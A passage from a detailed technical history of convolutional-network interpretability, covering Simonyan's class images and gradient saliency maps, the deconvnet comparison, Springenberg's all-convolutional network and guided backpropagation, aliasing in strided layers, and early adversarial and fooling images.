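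The search also finds only what the paper calls a "locally-optimal" image, one that no small change can improve, although a completely different image might do better. The two-pixel example with hidden units has two such images when λ is 0.5. With small steps, a search from (3, 1) ends at (2, −2), where the score minus the penalty is 4, and a search from (1, 3) ends at (−3, 2), where it is 6.5. The left pixel is brighter than the right in the first image and darker in the second, so someone who had only the first would be wrong about what raises the score most.

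Simonyan and colleagues started every search from the zero image, which gives one picture per class and doesn't show whether others exist. Running the search from several random images would only partly check for others, since Nguyen and colleagues report that different starting images often lead to similar results. Researchers still use the basic procedure with the same limit. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), for example, also settles for a local maximum.

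Even the best possible class image would represent a whole class with a single picture. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) produced eight distinct kinds of image that all activate the "grocery store" unit of one classifier. They argued that earlier methods ignored this variety and so mixed colours, parts, scales and orientations that don't belong together. A class image can therefore contain features that each raise the score but never occur together in a photograph. It also can't show why the network gave a particular photograph its label, because the search doesn't use any photograph.

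## December 2013: saliency maps from the gradient of the class score

The second method in the Oxford paper starts from a photograph. For an image I₀ and a class c, Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels by their influence on the class score S_c(I₀) and display the ranking as a picture, called a saliency map. The calculation uses the same input gradient as the search for a class image, but computes it only once, at the photograph, instead of repeatedly as the image changes.

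### The argument from a linear classifier

The paper begins with a classifier for which the ranking is obvious. A linear classifier computes

S_c(I) = w_c·I + b_c

where I is the image written out as one long list of pixel values, w_c is a list of weights of the same length, and b_c is a constant. Changing a pixel changes the score by the size of the change times the pixel's weight. The pixels with the largest weights, positive or negative, therefore have the most influence, and the ranking is the same for every image.

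In a ConvNet, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, so no fixed list of weights exists. But if the image changes only slightly, the score changes almost in proportion. The first-order Taylor expansion around I₀ expresses this:

S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w·(I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I = I₀

Multiplying out the bracket gives w·I + b, with b = S_c(I₀) − w·I₀, which has the same form as the linear classifier. The input gradient w takes the place of the weights, and because it differs from one photograph to the next, the ranking does too. Simonyan and colleagues note that Baehrens and colleagues had already used a similar technique for other kinds of classifier.

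They also interpret the pixels with the largest derivatives as those that need to change least to affect the score most, and write that "one can expect that such pixels correspond to the object location". The first claim follows from the definition of a derivative, but the second does not, because the Taylor expansion doesn't rule out a score that is most sensitive to the background. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, describe the method as assuming that salient regions are where the gradient is large.

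### From the gradient to a picture

For a greyscale image, the map shows the absolute value of each pixel's derivative. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and the map keeps the largest in absolute value:

M_ij = max_k |∂S_c/∂I_ijk|

Here i and j are the pixel's row and column, and k is the colour channel. If the three derivatives at a pixel are 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4, the map shows 0.9. It doesn't show that the 0.9 came from green, or that brightening all three channels together would change the score by only −0.3 per unit.

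Classifiers of the time usually averaged their predictions over ten cropped and mirrored versions of a photograph. The Oxford group likewise computed a saliency map for each of the ten versions and averaged them. The printed maps are for randomly selected test photographs, so they are better evidence than the twelve class images, whose selection the paper doesn't explain. Each map is for the class that the network scored highest, whether or not that class was correct.

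The method needs no training beyond the classifier's own and no information about where objects are. It is also fast, because one forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all pixels at once. Averaging over ten versions of the image takes ten of each. Estimating the same derivatives by changing one input value at a time would take 150,528 extra forward passes, and the occlusion test needs a forward pass for every position of the grey square. Dabkowski and Gal report that methods that search for the best region of a photograph to hide normally need more than 100 iterations. They consider gradient maps fast enough for real-time use but limited in quality.

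### Sensitivity and contribution

In the two-pixel example, the score at x = (3, 1) is 3 and the input gradient is (2, −3). The saliency map takes the absolute values of the gradient, so it is (2, 3), and the second pixel is brighter than the first.

The map ranks the second pixel, x2, first because the score would change faster if x2 changed, not because x2 contributed more to the score of 3. As long as x1 is larger than x2 and x2 is positive, the score is exactly 2x1 − 3x2. At (3, 1) that is 6 − 3, so on the simplest accounting x1 added 6 and x2 subtracted 3. At (30, 1), x1 adds 60 and x2 still subtracts 3, giving a score of 57, but the gradient is still (2, −3) and the map is still (2, 3).

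A pixel's contribution can also be defined as how far the score falls when that pixel is set to zero. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the score from 3 to 2, so its contribution is 1 instead of 6. This is because the unit h3, which is active only when x2 exceeds x1, then adds 3 to the score. Setting x2 to 0 raises the score to 6, so its contribution is again −3. The 2013 map doesn't attempt to divide a score among the pixels, but the attribution methods that followed from 2015 propose different rules for doing so.

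Taking the absolute value also discards the sign of the derivative, so a viewer can't tell from (2, 3) that brightening the first pixel raises the score while brightening the second lowers it. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, which calls the method "vanilla gradient", mentions displaying positive and negative values separately as an alternative. But the sign is easy to misread. A dog's nose is dark, so a network that has learned this may have negative derivatives there. A brighter nose would then lower the score for "dog", even though the dark nose counts in favour of "dog". The sign shows which way the brightness would have to change to raise the score, but judging whether the pixel supports the class also requires the pixel's own value.

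The Taylor expansion also holds only near the photograph. If x2 increases from 1 while x1 stays at 3, the score falls by 3 per unit, as the gradient predicts, until x2 reaches 3 and the score is −3. Then h1 switches off, h3 switches on, and the score rises by 2 per unit. Once x2 is above 6, the score is higher than it was at the start. The gradient at (3, 1) does not show this reversal. Zeiler and Fergus made a similarly large change when they covered a dog's face with a grey square, so a saliency map and an occlusion map of the same photograph can disagree without either being wrong.

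### Finding the object from labels alone

Simonyan and colleagues tested their expectation about object location in the 2013 ImageNet competition. Its localisation task asked for up to five class names per photograph, each with a box around the object. As Russakovsky and colleagues explain, an answer was correct if at least one of the five had the right class and its box overlapped enough with a box drawn by a person. The area shared by the two boxes, divided by the total area they covered, had to be above 0.5. The organisers supplied boxes for 523,966 of the training photographs, but Simonyan's team didn't use them. It obtained its boxes from the saliency maps of a network trained only on class labels.

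A saliency map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the head of a dog, so a box around the brightest pixels could be too small. The team therefore used colour to extend the region. They took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background. They then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the colours of each set.

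An existing program called GraphCut then labelled every pixel as object or background. It favours labels that fit the two colour models and boundaries where neighbouring pixels differ. The team kept the largest connected piece of the object region and drew the smallest box around it. They repeated this for each of the five highest-scoring classes.

The top-5 localisation error on the test photographs was 46.4%. The winner, *OverFeat* (2013) from New York University, had an error of 29.9% with a network trained to predict the coordinates of boxes. Only these two teams entered the task, according to ImageNet's results page. The Oxford paper emphasises the comparison with the group's own 2012 entry, which had learned from boxes and had an error of 50.0% on the same data.

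That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because a wrong class name also counts as a localisation error. The 2013 network failed to include the right class among its five guesses for 17.7% of the photographs, compared with 27.0% for the group's best classification entry in 2012. Dividing the share of fully correct answers by the share with the right class gives a rough measure of how well each system placed its boxes:

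| Entry | Used training boxes | Top-5 classification error | Top-5 localisation error | Good box, given the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2012 | Yes | 27.0% | 50.0% | 68% |
| Oxford, 2013, saliency maps | No | 17.7% | 46.4% | 65% |
| *OverFeat*, 2013 | Yes | 14.2% | 29.9% | 82% |

The last column is approximate, because the first and third rows use each team's best classification result, which may not come from the same submission as its boxes. On these figures, the saliency maps placed boxes slightly less well than the 2012 system did, and the lower overall error came from better classification. Still, maps from a network trained without boxes came remarkably close to a system trained with them. Krizhevsky and colleagues did better in 2012, winning the localisation task with an error of 34.2% using a model trained to predict boxes.

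Some of *OverFeat*'s lead came from combining many views of each photograph. On the validation photographs, its box predictor had an error of 40% from a single central crop and 30% when it combined predictions from many positions and four scales.

A later test suggests that better classifiers don't necessarily give more useful saliency maps. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports results for the gradient method on VGG-16, a deeper network from Oxford, using GrabCut, a related colour segmentation program. The classification error was 10.9% and the localisation error was 51.5%, so about 54% of the correctly classified photographs had a good box. The photographs and the segmentation program differed from those used in 2013, so the drop from 65% may not be due to the network alone.

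The competition result supports the limited claim that high-gradient pixels fall on the object often enough to start a colour segmentation. A network trained only on labels therefore carries usable information about location. It is harder to determine how much of the success is due to the map, because the Oxford paper doesn't report the error without GraphCut, or with a fixed patch in the middle of the photograph as the sample of object colours. ImageNet objects are also large, filling 35.8% of the picture in the average category, and a box around the entire photograph passes the overlap test whenever the object's own box fills more than half of it.

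### Why the right location is not proof

The localisation test compares a map with the object's position in the photograph, so even a perfect score would not show that the maps are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network computes. Dabkowski and Gal describe a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class with snow. A classifier could then get every polar bear right by detecting snow and ignoring the animal. A faithful map for this classifier would highlight the snow and fail the localisation test, while a map that outlined the bear would pass despite misrepresenting the classifier.

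A poor localisation result is just as ambiguous. *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations* (2021) shows gradient maps for an ordinary classifier of bird species in which the bright pixels are scattered rather than concentrated on the bird's body. The classifier may depend on the background, or the gradient may vary erratically from pixel to pixel, and the map alone doesn't show which. *Saliency Maps* illustrates the same problem with a photograph of a greyhound beside a book. The gradient map for VGG-16 highlights the dog but also some of the area around the book, and nobody knows whether it should, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

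One way round this is to train a network to rely on a feature that the experimenter has chosen. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a small ConvNet to distinguish cats from cars, with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top-left corner of every training picture of a car. The network learned to use the square. Its accuracy was 98.0% on test pictures with the square and 63.0% on pictures without it. The brightest point of the saliency map fell inside the square in 96.0% of the pictures that had one. For a network trained without the square, the brightest point never fell there.

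In this experiment the map correctly highlights a region away from the object, which the ImageNet test would have scored as a failure. When the square was absent, the brightest point still fell in the empty corner for 56.0% of the pictures. This makes sense if the map shows sensitivity, because adding a square would have changed the score even though there was none to contribute to it. The experiment comes from largely AI-written lecture notes and uses tiny pictures with a very conspicuous marker, so it shows that gradient maps can reveal a shortcut, not that they usually do.

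### The comparison with the deconvnet

Saliency maps and deconvnet projections both come from sending a signal backwards through a network after it has processed a photograph. Simonyan and colleagues compared the two procedures one type of layer at a time. Let f be the activation or class score to visualise, X_n the input to layer n in the forward pass, and R_n the deconvnet's reconstruction of X_n.

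At a convolutional layer with filter K_n, the two rules are

∂f/∂X_n = ∂f/∂X_{n+1} ⋆ K̂_n

R_n = R_{n+1} ⋆ K̂_n

where ⋆ stands for convolution and K̂_n is the flipped filter. Both procedures apply the same operation to whatever signal reaches them. They also agree at max-pooling. Only the largest value in a region affects the output, so the derivative is zero for all the others, and backpropagation sends the whole signal to the position of the maximum. The deconvnet does the same with its switches.

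The rules differ at the ReLU, where backpropagation goes by the sign of the forward input and the deconvnet by the sign of the returning signal:

∂f/∂X_n = ∂f/∂X_{n+1} · 1(X_n > 0)

R_n = R_{n+1} · 1(R_{n+1} > 0)

The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Four cases cover all the possibilities:

| Forward input | Returning signal | Gradient passes on | Deconvnet passes on |
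|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

In the second case the unit was active and lowered the score, but the deconvnet omits this effect. In the third the unit was inactive, so a small change in its input could not have affected the score, but the deconvnet passes the signal on anyway. The two rules are easy to confuse. *Saliency Maps* gives the correct formula for the deconvnet but describes it as using a record of which activations the forward pass had set to zero, which is what backpropagation does.

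Simonyan and colleagues concluded from this comparison that gradient-based visualisation "can be seen as the generalisation" of the deconvnet. They argued that the gradient can be computed for a unit in any layer, including the fully connected ones, whereas Zeiler and Fergus had visualised only convolutional layers. This is fair as a statement about how widely the two methods had been used.

The gradient is not strictly a generalisation of the deconvnet, because it doesn't include the deconvnet as a special case. The two signals differ in two of the four cases at a ReLU, and they pass through seven layers of ReLUs between a class score and the pixels in the Oxford network. The comparison also leaves out contrast normalisation, which Zeiler and Fergus skipped on the way back and whose derivative a true gradient would include. The gradient doesn't apply to a wider range of layers either, since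 the deconvnet's rule works equally well in a fully connected layer. It gave (−1, 1) in the two-pixel example, which has no convolutions.

The same example shows that the deconvnet's output is not a derivative of the score. The derivatives of S and −S must be opposites, and backpropagation gives (2, −3) and (−2, 3). For −S, the values returning to the three hidden units are −2, 1 and −3. The deconvnet blocks the two negative values and gives (0, 1), which is not the opposite of (−1, 1), its output for S. So, unlike the gradient in the Taylor expansion, the deconvnet's output doesn't measure how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel.

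The layer-by-layer comparison is more useful than the claim of generality because it shows that two methods that look very different are the same backward pass with different rules at the ReLU, apart from how they treat normalisation. It also makes other rules easy to imagine. A year later, *Striving for Simplicity* combined the two conditions so that a signal passes only in the first of the four cases.

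## December 2014: the all-convolutional network and guided backpropagation

The third rule for sending a signal back through a ReLU came from *Striving for Simplicity*, a December 2014 paper by Jost Tobias Springenberg, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Thomas Brox and Martin Riedmiller of the University of Freiburg. The paper investigated which parts of a ConvNet are needed for good accuracy. Other researchers had been adding refinements, such as more complicated activation functions, to the standard sequence of convolutions, max-pooling and fully connected layers. The Freiburg team removed parts instead, leaving a network of convolutions, ReLUs and one average at the end. Without max-pooling, the network has no switches, the records the deconvnet uses to place a returning signal, so the team needed another way to visualise it.

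### Pooling and convolution compared

Pooling and convolution both slide a window across a feature map. Let f_{x,y,u} be the value at position (x, y) in channel u, and let r be the stride. Pooling with a p-norm computes

s_{i,j,u} = ( Σ_h Σ_w |f_{ri+h, rj+w, u}|^p )^(1/p)

where h and w run over the positions in the window. A convolutional layer with weights θ computes, for output channel o,

c_{i,j,o} = ReLU( Σ_h Σ_w Σ_u θ_{h,w,u,o} · f_{ri+h, rj+w, u} )

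A higher p gives the largest value more influence on the result. For the region (1, 5; 2, 0), p = 1 gives 8, p = 2 gives about 5.5 and p = 4 gives about 5.03. As p grows, the result approaches 5, the value max-pooling returns.

The two formulas use the same window of the feature map, but pooling has no weights to learn and handles each channel separately, while a convolution adds up all the channels. The team suggested three possible reasons why pooling helps. The norm may make the network less sensitive to small shifts in the image, and keeping the channels separate may make training easier. Pooling also shrinks the feature map, so a filter in the next layer covers more of the photograph. The team guessed that only the shrinking matters, and a convolution with a stride of two can also shrink the map.

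One way to remove a pooling layer is to increase the stride of the convolution before it. This adds no weights, but it is equivalent to pooling that always keeps the top-left value of the region. In the example, it would return 1 and discard the 5. The other way is to keep the existing convolutions and replace the pooling layer with a new convolution that has a stride of two. The new layer learns how to combine the values in its window, but it adds weights. It also can't copy max-pooling exactly, because a single weighted sum followed by a ReLU can't compute a p-norm.

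The Freiburg team also replaced the fully connected layers with 1-by-1 convolutions, following an earlier design called Network in Network. In the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, fully connected layers hold at least 95% of the 60 million parameters. A 1-by-1 filter covers a single position and computes a weighted sum of the channels there. With ten such filters, one per class, every position gets ten scores, and each class's scores are averaged over all positions before the softmax. In the team's smaller networks, this last convolution has 192 input channels and a grid of 6 by 6 positions, so it needs 1,920 weights, while a fully connected layer with the same input would need 69,120.

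Leaving out the fully connected layers works only if each unit in the top convolutional layer covers enough of the image to recognise the object. In the team's trials, versions with fully connected layers had error rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher.

### The experiment on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Springenberg and colleagues started from three base networks, each with two max-pooling layers. Network A uses 5-by-5 filters, B adds a 1-by-1 convolution after each of them, and C uses pairs of 3-by-3 layers instead. They trained each network in four versions and measured the test error:

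| Base network | Max-pooling | No pooling, larger stride | Max-pooling plus extra convolution | All-convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.47% | 13.46% | 10.21% | 10.30% |
| B | 10.20% | 10.98% | 9.33% | 9.10% |
| C | 9.74% | 10.19% | 9.31% | 9.08% |

The all-convolutional version beats the base network in every row, but it also has more layers and more weights (about 1.28 million against 0.9 million for network A), so its advantage doesn't by itself show that max-pooling was harmful. The relevant control keeps max-pooling and adds an extra convolution before it. It has the same number of weights as the all-convolutional version and differs only in how it shrinks the feature map.

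Most of the improvement came from the added layers. For network C, adding the convolution while keeping the pooling lowers the error by 0.43 points, and removing the pooling lowers it by another 0.23. For network A, the extra convolution accounts for the whole gain, and the version that keeps the pooling is slightly better than the all-convolutional one. The gaps between these two versions range from 0.09 to 0.23 points, or 9 to 23 of the 10,000 test pictures. The paper gives one error per network and no spread over repeated training runs, so such gaps can't show that either design is better.

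The experiment supports the claim that a network can do without max-pooling if a learned layer does the downsampling. Increasing the stride alone was 0.45 to 0.99 points worse than the base network in all three cases, so pooling helps when nothing replaces it.

The team tuned only the learning rate for each network, choosing the best of four values. They had fixed the training schedule using base network A, and they warn that it may not suit every version equally well.

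The all-convolutional version of C also compared well with other published networks. Its error of 9.08% was lower than the best earlier result of 9.69%. Adding mirrored and shifted copies of the training pictures reduced it to 7.25%, compared with an earlier best of 7.97%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its error was 33.71% with the same settings. The best result on CIFAR-100 came from a network with pooling, a much larger one by Benjamin Graham that used a modified form of max-pooling and reached 31.45% in a single pass. The team also built an all-convolutional counterpart to Graham's network for CIFAR-10, which had a single-pass error of 4.41%, compared with 4.50% for Graham's.

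### Does the result hold for larger photographs?

For ImageNet, the team enlarged the all-convolutional version of network B to twelve convolutional layers. Its top-1 error was 41.2% on the central crop of each validation image, against 40.7% for the 2012 network. The new network had fewer than 10 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the 2012 network, and took about four days to train on one graphics card. The team called this a proof of concept. They did not train a version with pooling, because a full set of ImageNet experiments would have taken too much computing time. The new network kept the 2012 network's 11-by-11 filters and stride of four in the first layer, which Zeiler and Fergus had blamed a year earlier for aliasing.

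Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, compared max-pooling and strided convolution directly, using images of 128 by 128 pixels to reduce computation. They started from a network very similar to the 2012 network and changed one component at a time. Top-1 accuracy was 47.1% with max-pooling and 47.2% with strided convolution. Average pooling was clearly worse at 43.5%, and the sum of max-pooling and average pooling was best at 48.3%. They didn't test a network with both max-pooling and an extra convolution, the control from the CIFAR-10 experiment. Still, the near tie agrees with the Freiburg result. Treating the fully connected layers as convolutions and averaging their predictions over positions raised accuracy more, from 47.1% to 49.5%.

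In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018), Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the idea that pooling helps by making a network less sensitive to shifts and distortions. They warped ImageNet photographs by moving a grid of control points up to 10 pixels and measured how much the values in each layer changed, relative to how much they differed between two unrelated photographs. Before training, networks with max-pooling were less sensitive to the warping than networks with strided convolutions. After training, the two kinds had very similar sensitivity throughout their layers. The networks with pooling had become more sensitive during training, so pooling had given them more stability than the task required.

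Both kinds had also learned smoother filters, with smaller differences between neighbouring weights. A smooth filter partly averages over neighbouring positions, much as a pooling layer would. Training can therefore produce similar stability, so the first of the three reasons doesn't make pooling necessary for classifying photographs.

### Strided layers since 2014 and the problem of aliasing

Many later networks reduce resolution mainly with strided convolutions. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, counted the resolution-reducing layers in several popular designs. VGG (2014) has five max-pooling layers, ResNet (2015) has one max-pooling layer and four strided convolutions, and MobileNet-v2 (2018) has five strided convolutions and no pooling between layers. Averaging over positions at the end of the network also became common, and Mishkin and colleagues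 list GoogLeNet and ResNet among the networks that do it.

Both choices are still in use. *Evaluation of Convolutional Neural Network For Image Classification* (2026) describes a network with stride-two convolutions in three of its stages and a global average before the classifier. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) lists alternatives, including adaptive pooling and wavelet-based pooling.

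Replacing max-pooling with strided convolution did not solve aliasing. A layer with a stride of two computes the same responses as a layer with a stride of one but keeps only every second response. If the responses along a row are 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the layer may keep only the zeros, then only the ones after the image moves by one pixel.

The appendix of *Walrus* (2025), a paper on a model of fluids and other physical systems, gives an exact formula for this effect. Suppose a strided convolution reduces a row of N values to M values, so that the stride is P = N/M. Let û, ĝ and ŷ be the frequency components of the input, the filter and the output. Then, leaving out scaling factors,

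ŷ[k] = Σ_j ĝ[k + jM] · û[k + jM], with j running from 0 to P − 1

Each output frequency is a sum of P input frequencies, and their separate contributions can't be recovered from the output. With eight values and a stride of two, M is 4, so output frequency 0 combines input frequencies 0 and 4. Frequency 0 is the average level, and frequency 4 is the fastest alternation possible with eight values. The row 0, 1, 0, 1, … has an average of 0.5 and an alternating part of plus or minus 0.5. At the retained positions, these add up to 0 or 1, depending on the image's position. A filter that averages neighbouring pairs has ĝ[4] = 0, which removes the alternation before it can mix with the average, so the output is 0.5 for either position.

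Max-pooling has the same weakness. In Zhang's example, pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the row by one position first gives 1, 1, 1, 1.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how much this matters for whole networks. They moved 1000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and checked whether the most probable label changed. When they placed a small copy of the photograph inside a larger frame, the label changed close to 30% of the time for some networks. With ordinary crops, it changed between 5% and 14% of the time for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They also proved that a ConvNet with a stride of one throughout and a global average at the end gives the same output wherever the pattern is. Larger strides break this guarantee. In InceptionResNetV2 they multiply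 to about 60, so only one shift in 3,600 preserves the output exactly.

Zhang's remedy is to run the convolution with a stride of one, apply the ReLU, blur the result slightly and only then keep every second value. For ResNet-50, this raised the share of shifted pairs given the same label by 0.8 to 2.1 points, depending on the strength of the blur. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though blurring discards information. Azulay and Weiss still regard anti-aliasing as only a partial solution, because they also think networks learn to ignore shifts only for pictures that resemble the training set, and blurring doesn't change that.

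Later results were mixed. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) achieved perfect shift invariance without blurring by adapting how the network samples its feature maps, though its controlled tests used images whose edges wrap around. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) found that blurring helped most with a stride, and that on CIFAR-10 it greatly reduced shift invariance in a network without subsampling. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) connects aliasing with the numerical stability of strided layers, and *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) removes high frequencies before downsampling in a network designed to be interpretable.

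### A network without switches

The deconvnet needs switches from a particular photograph only because of the max-pooling layers. In an all-convolutional network, which has none, it can project a unit back to the pixels without a photograph, which should show what the unit itself has learned. This worked only for the first three layers of the ImageNet network. The pictures included the striped edge detectors that ConvNets usually have in their first layer, but here they did not appear until the third.

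It failed for higher layers, which *Striving for Simplicity* attributes to invariance. A single picture can represent a unit in a low layer, which responds to roughly one pattern, but not a unit in a high layer, which responds to many different inputs. The backward pass can show clearly what a high-layer unit responds to in a photograph only if it uses information from that photograph.

Without switches, the deconvnet uses almost no information from the photograph, just the position and strength of the chosen activation. Doubling the activation doubles every value on the way back, so a given unit produces the same picture for every photograph, only brighter or fainter.

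The plain gradient doesn't have this problem because its rule at the ReLU uses the forward input. The pattern of active and inactive units differs from photograph to photograph, and that pattern shapes the result even in a network without pooling. The team therefore kept the gradient's condition and added the deconvnet's. With X_n for the forward input to a ReLU and R_{n+1} for the signal returning to it, guided backpropagation passes on

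R_n = R_{n+1} · 1(X_n > 0) · 1(R_{n+1} > 0)

The signal passes through a unit only if the unit was active and the signal is positive. "Guided" refers to the second condition, which adds guidance from the layers above to ordinary backpropagation. This condition blocks the signal at units that lower the activation the user wants to explain.

### The three rules on the two-pixel example

In the two-pixel example, where S = 2h1 − h2 + 3h3 and only h3 is inactive, the signals 2, −1 and 3 return to the hidden units. Each rule lets a different set of them through:

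| Rule | Through h1 | Through h2 | Through h3 | Result at the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | 0 | (2, −3) |
| Deconvnet | 2 | 0 | 3 | (−1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, −2) |

Because h1 is the ReLU of x1 − x2, the signal of 2 becomes 2 at the first pixel and −2 at the second. The guided rule blocks everything else. The result has the same signs as the gradient, unlike the deconvnet's result, but it understates the effect of the second pixel. It omits the part of that effect that runs through h2, because h2 lowers the score.

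The −2 also shows that guided backpropagation can give negative values at the pixels, because the rule applies at the ReLUs and there is no ReLU between the first layer of weights and the image. Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023), in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, use a variant that displays only positive evidence, which would leave (2, 0). They describe a pixel as prominent only if some path connects it to the output through active units, with a positive derivative at every step. They argue that most features are absent from any given photograph, so including evidence from absent features would make the map harder to read. But h2 in the example is active, and the guided rule still drops it, so someone who wants to know why a score is low would miss whatever in the photograph lowers it.

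Describing the rule in terms of paths is also slightly too simple for a deep network. The rule applies to the sum of the signals reaching each unit from above. If a unit receives 3 along one path and −1 along another, it passes on 2, so the negative path still affects the result. If it receives 1 and −3, it passes on nothing, and the positive path's contribution is lost.

The guided result is not the gradient of the score. *Striving for Simplicity* says in a figure caption that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet compute "an imputed version" of a gradient, but it doesn't name a function that has either result as its true gradient. The two-pixel example is simple enough for such a function to exist. Its guided result is the gradient of 2h1 + 3h3, which is the same network with h2 removed. In a deeper network, the sign of the signal at a unit can depend on which units above it are active,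 and therefore on the photograph. The rule may then remove different units for different photographs, so in general no single reduced network accounts for all the maps.

The numbers in a guided map therefore have no fixed meaning. Unlike gradient entries, they don't measure how the score changes when a pixel gets brighter.

### Sharper pictures as evidence

Springenberg and colleagues compared the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation by visualising strong activations in the highest layers of the all-convolutional ImageNet network. The deconvnet needs switches from max-pooling layers, so to make the comparison fair they replaced the trained network's strides with 2-by-2 max-pooling. Guided backpropagation produced the clearest pictures and worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them.

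The team acknowledged that inserting pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, because the network had not been trained with it. As a control, they visualised units in the last layer of CaffeNet, a public version of the 2012 architecture that has max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet, so the late insertion of pooling cannot be the only cause of the difference.

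The paper describes the guided rule's reconstructions as "significantly more accurate" but does not measure accuracy. Its evidence is a set of pictures, including four photographs for the last convolutional layer, in which the guided reconstructions are visibly sharper. The team did not repeat the test that Zeiler and Fergus had used for the deconvnet, which was to cover the highlighted regions and see whether the activation fell. The comparison therefore establishes that the rule produces clean pictures from a network without pooling, but not that they are faithful to what the network computes.

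Part of the sharpness follows from the rule itself, whatever the network has learned. At every ReLU, guided backpropagation blocks every signal that the gradient blocks, as well as all negative signals. Joshi and Guerzhoy note that a guided map therefore has many more zero pixels than a gradient map. In *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) show both maps for one photograph, using a ResNet-34. The guided map has fewer pixels with high values, but they describe it as only "slightly sharper".

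Grün and colleagues took sharpness as a sign of progress. On photographs of an indigo bunting and a saxophone, they found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures of the methods in their software library. They also compared guided maps from four networks on two other photographs and found that networks with lower error rates had more sharply focused maps. They suggested that such maps can help explain why one architecture performs better than another. However, the four networks also differ in depth and structure. A deeper network has more ReLUs at which the rule can block a signal, so its maps might be sparser even if what it had learned was no better.

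Joshi and Guerzhoy trained a version of VGG-16 to detect which way up a photograph is, with 98.5% accuracy on a standard collection of scenes, and used guided backpropagation to explain individual answers. For one photograph that the network got wrong, the map showed the outline of a wine glass. They suggested that the network had mistaken the glass for a lamp or other light fixture, which is usually a reliable cue indoors, but they call their interpretations "necessarily speculative". Covering the glass and running the network again would have shown whether the answer depended on it, though not whether the network had mistaken it for a light fixture.

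Guided backpropagation remained popular for its fine detail, and Guided Grad-CAM later combined it with a coarser map of the regions that matter for a class. But when other researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, the guided pictures changed very little.

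## 2014 to 2026: from class images to feature visualisation

Running a class image through the network shows how highly it scores for its class, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the picture resembles the class. Researchers established this between late 2013 and 2015, then looked for ways to restrict the search for high-scoring images to ones that people can interpret. They also applied the search to units and combinations of units anywhere in the network, which is now called feature visualisation.

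### High scores without resemblance

The first evidence came in the same month as the Oxford paper. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from a correctly classified photograph x and looked for the smallest change r that would give it a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with all pixel values between 0 and 1

Here f(x) is the label the network ranks highest. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised c‖r‖ plus the training loss for label l, and adjusted c. This is close to the search for a class image, except that it starts from a photograph and penalises distance from that photograph rather than from the average image.

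They found such a change for every image and every network they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. For the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, the average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The altered photographs they printed look the same as the originals, but the network labels all of them "ostrich".

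Random changes of this size reduce accuracy far less. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of 0.063 reduced one small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as strong left 51% of the digits correctly classified. Some adversarial examples also fool networks they were not made for. Those made for a digit network with two layers of 200 units fooled a network with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, whereas somewhat stronger random noise never did.

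A year later, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced pictures that get near-certain labels but, unlike adversarial examples, don't look like photographs of anything. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes pictures at random and keeps any that get a higher probability for some class than every earlier picture. The method doesn't use gradients, so backpropagation can't have caused the results.

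Changing pixels independently, the algorithm produced coloured static. After 20,000 rounds the median probability over the 1000 ImageNet classes was only 21.59%, but for 45 classes the static reached at least 99%. A second version built pictures from mathematical functions of position, which tend to produce symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 rounds its median probability was 88.11%, similar to that for real photographs. Most people would not recognise these pictures without the label, though many show a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball".

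People had already used the second version's encoding to evolve recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, so the encoding can't explain the failure. The classifier did not require a whole object. In many pictures, removing some copies of a repeated motif lowered the probability slightly, which suggests that extra fox ears count as extra evidence for a fox.

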